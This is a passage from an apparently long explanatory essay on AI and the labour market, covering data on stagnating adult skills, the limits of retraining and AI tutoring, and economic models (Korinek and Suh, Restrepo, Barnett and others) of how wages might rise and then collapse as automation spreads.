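The last step of Elliott's test is about how far education can raise people's skills. So far, adults' skills have mostly stagnated or declined. The OECD's *How adults’ proficiency in key information-processing skills has changed* compares 27 countries and regions that took part in both rounds of its survey, usually 11 years apart. Literacy improved in only two, Finland and Denmark, and declined in 11. Numeracy improved in eight and declined in seven. In most places, literacy fell among the least skilled tenth of adults.

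American adults' literacy scores fell by 12 points between 2017 and 2023, and their numeracy scores by 7, according to Education Week (2024). For comparison, each of the middle levels is 50 points wide.

Ageing and immigration explain some of the changes, since older people and recent migrants tend to score lower. The survey also moved entirely to tablets, whereas about a quarter of people used paper in the first round. The OECD allowed for this switch and still found large declines in several countries, even though more people had been to college by the second round.

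Teenagers' test results give little reason to expect a recovery. The OECD's *The State of Global Education, according to PISA* reports that average scores in OECD countries fell by 28 points in reading and 22 in mathematics between 2015 and 2025. PISA uses a different scale from the adult survey. The share of students who read quickly but inaccurately nearly doubled between 2018 and 2025, to 9%.

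In 2023, 35% of Finnish adults were at Level 4 or 5 in literacy, the highest share any country has achieved. That was up from 22% in the earlier round and almost three times the OECD average. The average Finn scored 38 points higher than the average American, while people with a college-level education scored 33 points higher than those who only finished secondary school. The quality of education therefore seems to matter at least as much as the number of years.

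Even so, nearly two-thirds of Finns were at Level 3 or below. Finland's average rose by 15 points in 11 years, a pace at which a full level would take about 37 years. AI rose by a level in five years, by the experts' ratings. If AI had stopped at Level 3, about a third of adults in a country that matched Finland could still have read better than AI. Now that AI can answer nearly all such reading questions, no improvement in ordinary reading would put people ahead of it.

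### Schooling and retraining

Education makes people more able, which contradicts the strongest form of the argument's premise about ability. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 42 datasets covering more than 600,000 people, from studies that could separate the effect of schooling from the tendency of brighter children to stay at school longer. Some compared children just before and after a law raised the school-leaving age. Each additional year of schooling raised intelligence scores by 1 to 5 points, and by about 2 in the studies of law changes.

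These gains can be roughly converted into literacy points on the adult survey by comparing standard deviations, which are 15 points for intelligence and 55 for literacy. If schooling affected both equally, a gain of 2 intelligence points per year of school would correspond to about 7 literacy points, and someone would need about seven more years of school to rise one level. With a gain of 5 intelligence points per year, they would need about three. Reading may respond to teaching more than general intelligence does, but these studies are about children and teenagers. A 45-year-old with a family can rarely spend even three years in a classroom.

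Trials of adult retraining usually measure jobs and pay instead of test scores. *What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2018) combined more than 200 evaluations of programmes for people out of work. Training raised the chance of having a job by about 2 percentage points in the first year after the programme and by 6 or 7 points later. Only a minority of these evaluations assigned people at random. *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (Fortson and colleagues, 2017) describes a large randomised American trial in which offering people money for training had not raised their earnings after 30 months, compared with job-search help.

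Programmes that prepare people for a particular industry do better. Katz, Roth and colleagues (2022) reviewed several randomised trials of them in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* and found that they raised earnings by roughly 12% to 34%, a large gain for low-paid workers. But the programmes screened applicants for basic skills and motivation, so the results may not apply to the people furthest from meeting employers' requirements. Some of the courses taught computer support, which AI has since become good at.

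The least skilled adults are hard to reach with training. The OECD reports in *Navigating Life with Low Literacy and Numeracy* (2026) that they take part in it about half as often as everyone else. Many don't realise that their skills are weak, had a bad time at school, or can't afford to lose pay while they train. Free lessons at work that are tied to the person's job are among the more promising approaches. In countries such as Japan and Italy, most low-skilled adults are just below Level 2, and a short course may be enough. In Chile and Germany, many are much further behind and need long, intensive teaching.

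Retraining can therefore help many people get better jobs, but the evidence doesn't suggest it can raise most of a workforce by a level or two within a decade. None of these trials tested whether people could keep retraining as machines took over one job after another.

### AI as a tutor

AI could change this by giving everyone a cheap, patient private teacher. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025) describes a trial in Nigeria in which secondary-school students used a GPT-4 chatbot in after-school lessons with a teacher present. After six weeks, they scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than students who had not been offered the lessons. An equal gain in adult literacy would be about 17 points, or a third of a level, which is more than Finland gained in 11 years. But the students had more teaching time than the comparison group, and part of the test was about AI and computers.

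*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared a carefully designed AI tutor with a good university class. Harvard physics students learned more than twice as much with the tutor as in the class, and in less time. The trial covered only two lessons, and the students were already near the top in ability.

Giving students an ordinary chatbot can have the opposite effect. In an experiment with about 1,000 high-school students in Türkiye, those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on mathematics exercises, and those with a version designed as a tutor did 127% better, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OECD warns AI boosts grades but not lasting learning*. Bastani and colleagues, who ran the experiment, found that on a later test without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. The tutor,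 which gave hints instead of answers, avoided most of this harm, but its users did no better on the test than students without AI.

The OECD's *Digital Education Outlook 2026* similarly concludes, from a wider range of research, that tools which supply answers can improve the work students hand in without improving what they learn. Schleicher wrote in September that AI should be a "scaffold, not a crutch", according to The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026).

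The OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* reports that 46% of students in OECD countries used chatbots at least once a week to help them learn. Higher-performing students tended not to use AI. This doesn't show that AI lowered the others' scores, because struggling students have more reason to ask for help. Reading scores had also been falling before chatbots appeared.

Good AI tutoring is probably the best hope of raising skills faster than schools have. But the successful trials lasted weeks or less, and nobody has shown that AI tutoring can move low-skilled adults up a whole level. People also have less reason to learn a skill if AI will do the task for them. Better AI would improve the tutor but also raise the machine level.

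### Different skills instead of higher ones

A common reply is that people should learn different skills instead of competing with AI at reading and arithmetic. Elliott agrees that many workers will have to, but argues that those skills will also help only if most people are, or could become, better at them than machines.

Several of the skills usually suggested do badly on this test. One is adaptability, which the OECD measures with problems that change while the person is solving them. Only 5% of adults reach the top level, and 13% do in Finland. Critical thinking and creativity also do badly, because Elliott doubts that people can do much of either at work if they can't answer a question like the one about genetically modified foods, and most adults can't. People who are weak in one of these skills also tend to be weak in others. Two-thirds of adults with low foundational skills are weak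 in both literacy and numeracy.

The OECD's 2023 report suggested teaching students to use AI for reading and arithmetic. That is useful in the many jobs where AI can't finish the work alone. But checking AI's answers can require noticing a subtle mistake in a long text, which is a Level 4 skill in the adult survey. Teenagers' reading has declined most steeply in such skills, including evaluating information and connecting several sources.

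The reply is strongest for physical work and everyday care. Nearly every healthy adult can tidy a cluttered room, help a frail person out of bed or notice that a child is upset, and robots are still bad at all of these. People need less training for such work than to become expert readers, although skilled trades take years to learn. In Elliott's terms, machines are still near Level 1 in these skills, so most people outperform them.

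AI has not yet overtaken most people in everything, even if it has in reading. But a skill that almost everyone has usually earns little, and displaced office workers would also compete for the jobs that use it.

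## Can people still earn a living if machines do everything better?

Even if AI and robots became better than people at everything, including caring, cooking and plumbing, some economists would still expect people to have jobs, because of comparative advantage. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a post on the economist Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, uses a textbook example. A venture capitalist is better than a secretary at both making deals and typing, and in fact types faster than anyone else. The venture capitalist still pays the secretary to type, because an hour spent typing is an hour not spent on deals that are worth far more.

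The last premise of the ladder-of-skill argument is that no employer would pay the wage floor or more for anything a person below the machine level can offer. The secretary does have something to offer, but whether it would earn a living wage depends on how much it costs to have a machine do the same work.

### A worked example

Suppose that in an hour a machine can make either 20 units of product A or 4 units of product B, and a person can make either 1 unit of A or 2 of B. The machine is better at both, but it gives up 5 units of A for every unit of B it makes. The person gives up only half a unit of A, and so has a comparative advantage in B.

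Suppose also that companies compete until each product sells for what it costs to make by machine, and that machines still make some of the B.

| | Machines plentiful | Machines scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a machine-hour | $2 | $40 |
| Price of one A | $0.10 | $2 |
| Price of one B | $0.50 | $10 |
| Most a person can earn in an hour making A | $0.10 | $2 |
| Most a person can earn in an hour making B | $1 | $20 |

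In both cases, the person should make B and can always find a buyer. Many people could live on $20 an hour, but hardly anyone in a rich country could live on $1. Comparative advantage guarantees that people have something to trade, but they may still earn no more than the wage floor from it.

A machine needs half an hour to make 2 units of B, so an hour of the person's work is worth at most half a machine-hour, whatever a machine-hour costs. In both columns, half a machine-hour buys 10 units of A, ten times what the person could make in an hour without trading. So someone who needed only A and B would be no worse off when machines were plentiful. Low pay is a problem because people also need things that cheap machines may not make much cheaper, such as land to live on.

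### Pay and the wage floor

With a wage floor of $10 an hour, a worker has to make at least one unit of B an hour when machine-hours cost $40. When machine-hours cost $2, the worker has to make 20 units an hour, five times as many as a machine. So an increase in the number of machines can raise the output required to get hired beyond what a person can produce, even if the machines themselves don't improve.

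If the floor is a legal minimum wage, a government can lower it, and more people will find work at lower pay. But if the floor is the cost of food and rent, lowering the minimum wage won't help anyone who cannot live on less.

Supervision and mistakes also reduce what a worker is worth to an employer. Suppose checking the person's work takes a quarter of a machine-hour for every hour worked, and one unit in ten is faulty. At $40 a machine-hour, checking costs $10 and the faults cost $2, so work that seemed to be worth $20 gains the employer only $8, which is below the floor. If checking took half a machine-hour, the work would be worth nothing however scarce machines became, because the cost of checking would rise with the price of a machine-hour.

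A reader of the blog Second Thoughts defends comparative advantage against such objections, pointing out that people may do worse work but will also be much cheaper. This holds only until their pay falls below what they need to live on.

Amodei argues that comparative advantage starts to break down if AI is thousands of times more productive than people, because even tiny transaction costs (the costs of arranging an exchange) could make trading with people pointless. If AI were a thousand times as productive at everything, an hour of human work would save 3.6 seconds of machine time. If describing the task and checking the result took four seconds of machine time, hiring the person would be a waste.

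*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a study by researchers at Google DeepMind, gives an example of how much the wage floor can matter. Its model economy has 12 specialists (coders and writers) and two coordinators. Firms can also rent copies of an AI system for 1 unit of money each. Anyone who doesn't work gets a fixed amount, which acts as the wage floor.

With a floor of 0.25, all 12 specialists still have jobs after AI has become better than every person at coding, writing and coordination. But their pay falls from 4.15 without AI to 0.39 once AI is better than everyone at coding and writing. With a floor of 1, all 12 can lose their jobs at once, even to an AI system less than half as good as they are at their own speciality. They lose them when AI becomes good enough at coordination for firms staffed only by AI to undercut firms staffed only by people. Imas and colleagues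 chose these numbers for illustration.

### Working horses

The usual comparison is with working horses. *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900* quotes Gregory Clark's figures for England, which had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. Clark points out that all of the horses could have stayed in work at a low enough wage, but their work had become worth less than their feed.

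Machines at first increased the demand for horses. The railway cut the number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833, but horses still had to carry people and goods to and from the stations. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* reports that the number of horses working in transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Like the cash machine, the railway took over part of the work and increased demand for the rest, until another machine could do the remaining work too.

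Cheaper feed did not save the horses, because feed was only part of the cost of keeping them. Noahpinion emphasises the city land that stables took up and the time people spent looking after the animals. Both had become more valuable for other purposes. People could have a similar problem if AI made food and clothes cheap while data centres made land and energy expensive.

The Nobel-winning economist Wassily Leontief compared human workers with horses. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), he used the comparison to criticise the usual measure of labour productivity, which is output divided by the number of workers. If tractors replace horses and the harvest stays the same, the harvest per horse keeps rising until the last horse has gone. Rising productivity therefore does not show that workers are safe from replacement. In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment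 and Unemployment* (1983), Leontief expected people to lose their place as the most important factor in production, as horses had on farms. In a passage reprinted by the website Fabius Maximus (2015), he says that a machine can in principle replace anyone who works by following specific instructions.

The comparison fails in several ways, because people own property, vote and buy things. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect wages to collapse but most people to be much better off, partly because they will have income from investments. The article is on the website of a company with an interest in automating work. People with the fewest skills tend to have the least to invest, but even those without savings can vote for taxes on AI companies and a public income. Amodei worries that this protection may weaken, because democracy ultimately depends on the economy needing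 the population.

People are also customers and can choose to pay for human service, though many have happily given it up when a machine was more convenient. They can keep paying for human service only if they have money from some source.

These are good reasons to expect that people will not share the fate of horses. But property and votes do not make anyone's work more valuable, and someone living comfortably on a public income may still be unable to compete for any job.

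### Why wages can rise and then fall

The example with two products assumes that machines can already do everything. Korinek and Suh's model shows what can happen on the way there, as the automation index, I, passes more and more complex tasks. The economy's output is

Y = A × [∫ y(i)^((σ − 1)/σ) dΦ(i)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here y(i) is how much the economy does of a task with complexity i, Φ(i) is the share of tasks at or below that complexity, and A is the level of technology. The parameter σ measures how easily one task can replace another. Korinek and Suh generally assume σ is below 1, so the tasks depend on each other, as a house needs both walls and a roof. Machines or people can do tasks below the index, so y(i) = k(i) + ℓ(i), where k is machines and ℓ is labour. Only people can do tasks above it, so y(i) = ℓ(i).

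Suppose there are nine machines for every person, σ is ½ and A is 1. If Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, output per person is 1/[Φ²/9 + (1 − Φ)²] for Φ up to 90%.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output per person | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 70% | 6.9 | 4.3 |
| 80% | 9.0 | 3.2 |
| 90% or more | 10.0 | 1.0 |

Automation has two opposite effects on pay. It raises pay by letting plentiful machines take over a task, which frees people for the tasks only they can do and increases output. But it also lowers pay by crowding the same number of people into fewer tasks, so each extra worker there adds less. The first effect is stronger early on and the second later. In this example, once machines can do 90% of the tasks, a person earns only as much as a machine, because people are no scarcer in their remaining tasks than machines are in the others.

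When 80% of tasks are automated, the wage is still more than three times its starting level, but it falls by more than two-thirds by the time 90% are automated. The fall can be even more abrupt. When Korinek and Suh set σ to 0.2, with ten machines per person, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks and soon afterwards drop by about 85%. We would therefore expect to have seen two centuries of rising wages whether wages will keep rising or are close to a peak.

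### Four scenarios

The number of machines in that table is fixed. In reality, automation makes machines more profitable, so investors build more of them. This makes people scarce relative to machines again and raises their pay. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and investment, and simulate it in four scenarios.

| Scenario | Progress of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
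| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year and never finish | Rise with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines quickly take over many tasks, but some hard ones always remain | Collapse, then recover from about the ninth year |

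The 5 and 20 years come from a range that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave in 2023. In the baseline AGI scenario, the economy eventually grows by 18% a year while wages stay flat. Korinek and Suh's starting values imply that these wages are about 64% below their starting level. Pay of $37 an hour, roughly the American average, would fall to about $13, and pay of $15 would fall to about $5, making the lower-paid worker much more likely to fall below the floor. The parameters are illustrative, so these amounts are not forecasts.

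Which scenario occurs depends on two assumptions: that there will always be enough tasks too complex for machines, and that investment will keep up with automation. If machines can do everything, no amount of investment prevents the collapse in these scenarios.

Even the bout of automation, the most hopeful of the three scenarios with rapid automation, would be bad for people near the wage floor. In the model, they work for low pay until conditions improve. Real workers who could not live on that pay would be out of work for years, and some might never work again.

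### When workers are unequal

Everyone in those four scenarios has the same abilities. An extension of the model gives each worker a maximum skill. In it, people whom machines have overtaken earn A, and everyone else shares the benefits of being scarce. The table applies Korinek and Suh's formula to the invented workforce of 100, again with nine machines per person, and uses invented shares of tasks.

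| Machine level | Share of tasks machines can do | People overtaken | Their wage | Everyone else's wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 7 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 70% | 50 | 1.0 | 6.7 |
| 8 | 95% | 93 | 1.0 | 31.8 |

The wage of a person at level 7 rises from 2.5 to 6.7, and then they lose most of it. By the end, 93 of the 100 people earn the minimum, and the other seven, the stars, each earn almost 32 times as much. The average wage still rises from 2.4 to 3.2, so average pay is a bad measure of whether most workers are doing well.

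With a wage floor between 1.0 and 2.5, everyone overtaken by machines would be out of work rather than badly paid. This result depends on the limit to each person's skill.

### When computing power can do all work

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale University who also advises Anthropic, works out where pay would eventually settle if computing power could do all work and kept growing. He distinguishes two kinds of work. Bottleneck work is essential for growth, and might include producing food and energy, advancing science and keeping order. Supplementary work is valuable, but the economy can keep growing without more of it. It might include crafts, hospitality and design.

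In this model, AI eventually works on every bottleneck task. If only people did one of these essential tasks, their limited numbers would soon hold back the rest of a growing economy, so it would be worth using computing power for that task too. People may still do some bottleneck work alongside AI, and some supplementary work may be left entirely to them.

The long-run wage for someone whose most valuable kind of work AI also does is

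W = A × CEU

where A is now the price of a unit of computing power, and CEU (compute-equivalent units) is the amount needed to replace the worker at the task where they save the most. This is the same rule as in the worked example, where an hour of the person's work replaced half a machine-hour. People who do work that AI leaves alone earn less than A × CEU, because otherwise it would pay to automate it.

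This conflicts with Noahpinion's suggestion that people in a very rich society might readily pay $300 for a haircut. If AI could cut hair using $30 of computing power, competition would keep the price close to $30, however rich the customers were. Wages in Restrepo's model therefore stop growing with the economy, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

The model also has a more cheerful result, which is that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AI. To prove this, Restrepo imagines sending a small representative group of workers to a zone without AI, where they produce as much as people did before AI. In the model, the economy already uses everyone as productively as possible, so moving them cannot raise total output. They must therefore have been producing, and earning, at least as much outside the zone.

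This fits the table in which wages rise and then fall, because wages are the same when machines can do everything as when they can do nothing. People lose the extra pay they had earned by doing what machines could not. The guarantee is only that total wages won't fall below their level before any automation, so they could still fall far below today's level, and particular groups could lose heavily.

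If AI learns to do a task when computing power is already plentiful, people with that skill may lose much of their pay at once. If computing power is scarce, companies automate more slowly, and workers have time to move to other tasks.

Restrepo's guarantee also requires that labour and computing power be the only scarce resources. Real people in a zone without AI would need land and energy, and might have to outbid AI companies for them. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, makes this the centre of a more pessimistic forecast. He uses the formula

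Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

where L is all labour, including AI that can replace people, K is capital, W is land, and a + b + c = 1. If labour and capital both grow n times larger on the same land, the wage is multiplied by n^(−c). With c at 0.1, a thousandfold expansion would halve wages unless technology, A, doubled.

AI might improve technology that fast or faster, so Barnett thinks wages could rise for many years. He expects them to fall once innovation approaches physical limits. They could fall below what people need to live on, because machines may need less energy than a person to do the same work. Barnett guesses that wages have about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100. These probabilities depend on his judgement of when innovation will slow and don't come from the formula.

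Korinek and Suh find a similar effect in their business-as-usual scenario. When they add a resource that is in fixed supply and receives a tenth of all income, wages peak after about 10 years, even though some tasks can always be done only by people.

### The case for scarce computing power

The optimists' best argument is that computing power may stay too valuable to use on most of the work people do. In an example from Noahpinion, a certain amount of computing power can provide a medical appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor's is worth $200. But the same computing power could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. Using it for the appointment would produce $1,000 less value, so the human doctor keeps the job.

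Smith argues that this remains true however much computing power there is, because more AI makes society richer, which increases demand for AI's most valuable uses and makes it expensive to use AI for anything else. Chips are also hard to produce. By a rule of thumb called Rock's law, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years.

Computing power is still fairly scarce. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million copies of a leading model at once. The American labour force is about 170 million people. But the same chips could run billions of copies of more efficient open models, and many jobs may not need a leading model.

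The cost of a given level of AI performance has also been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the $40 machine-hour in the worked example would cost about $3 after a year, and the most the person could earn would drop from $20 to about $1.50. Pay depends on both the price of an hour on a chip and the number of hours it takes to replace the worker. Smith may be right that new uses will keep the price high, but better software keeps reducing the number of hours, so wages can fall even while chips get more expensive.

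Smith acknowledges that the argument works only if the scarce resource is one that AI needs and people don't. People don't need chips, but they do need energy and land, and AI companies could bid up the prices of both until ordinary people could not afford them. Farming companies already use most of the water in the Colorado River, which has sometimes left households short. Part of the optimistic case therefore depends on politics. When Smith reposted the essay in 2026, he added that he had claimed only that high-paying jobs were possible, and that laws might have to limit the energy and land data centres use.

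### Physical bottlenecks

Physical work might also keep people's pay up. In a Brookings Institution paper, *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, Kording and Marinescu (2025) divide the economy into an intelligence sector, whose work people could do remotely, and a physical sector, which includes surgery and classroom teaching as well as manual labour. The intelligence sector may be very large, since about 60% of American workers could work remotely at the height of the pandemic.

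Most products need both intelligence and physical work. A restaurant meal needs a recipe and a cook, and even a perfect recipe doesn't let the cook serve unlimited customers. Kording and Marinescu call this limit intelligence saturation. For example, suppose output is 2/(1/P + 1/I), where P is physical work and I is intelligence. If both start at 1, output is 1. Ten times as much intelligence raises output to about 1.8, but no amount can raise it above 2 without more physical work.

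As AI takes over intelligence tasks, people move into physical work. In the main simulation, wages first rise because the economy produces more, then fall as people crowd into physical work. But if the amount of AI doubles every six months, wages rise throughout the transition and level off some time after AI has taken over all the intelligence work. Very fast growth in AI can be better for workers than slower growth, provided physical work remains hard to automate.

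The results depend on whether intelligence can replace physical work. If it can, as when an online course is nearly as good as a classroom, cheap intelligence products compete with the people who have moved into physical jobs, and wages fall more steeply late in the transition. If customers need both intelligence and physical work, extra intelligence makes physical workers more valuable. Kording and Marinescu therefore recommend investing in buildings, machines and other equipment to raise the pay of people who move into physical jobs.

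They also identify an early warning sign that statistical agencies could track, which is a fall in the share of people working in the intelligence sector. In their model, automation cannot reduce wages unless that share falls. A fall would not prove that wages were about to drop, because higher output could make up for it.

The model assumes that workers can move freely between the two sectors, which weakens it as an answer to the ladder-of-skill argument. In the model, an analyst can become a surgeon or a roofer without retraining, and nobody is too old, ill or clumsy for physical work. The model also relies on robots improving much more slowly than software.

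### Jobs reserved for people

People might keep some work because customers or voters want them to, or because nobody can measure whether a machine has done it well. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that AI will replace people mainly where results are easy to measure, whatever the level of skill. Pay for easily measured work falls towards the cost of computing power once a machine costs less than the wage floor. Pay for work that is hard to measure can keep rising as the economy grows, but only until somebody finds a way to measure it.

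Korinek and Suh suggest that reserved jobs might not last either. If AI judges were much fairer than human ones, it would be hard to justify leaving decisions to people. Robots might also become so lifelike that customers could no longer tell them from humans. Restrepo also doubts that many people would insist on a human therapist if they could have a tireless AI with the skills of the world's best therapists, though such an AI might need too much computing power to be practical.

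Governments could slow automation by law instead. Korinek and Suh calculate that wages would keep growing instead of collapsing if a government let automation proceed normally for the first 14 years of their 20-year scenario, then held it to the pace that makes wages grow fastest. They find that the economy would lose little output at first, but would eventually give up almost everything it could have produced with full automation. A government could also allow full automation and share out the much larger output. This could make people richer than the protected jobs would, but it wouldn't restore the value of their work.
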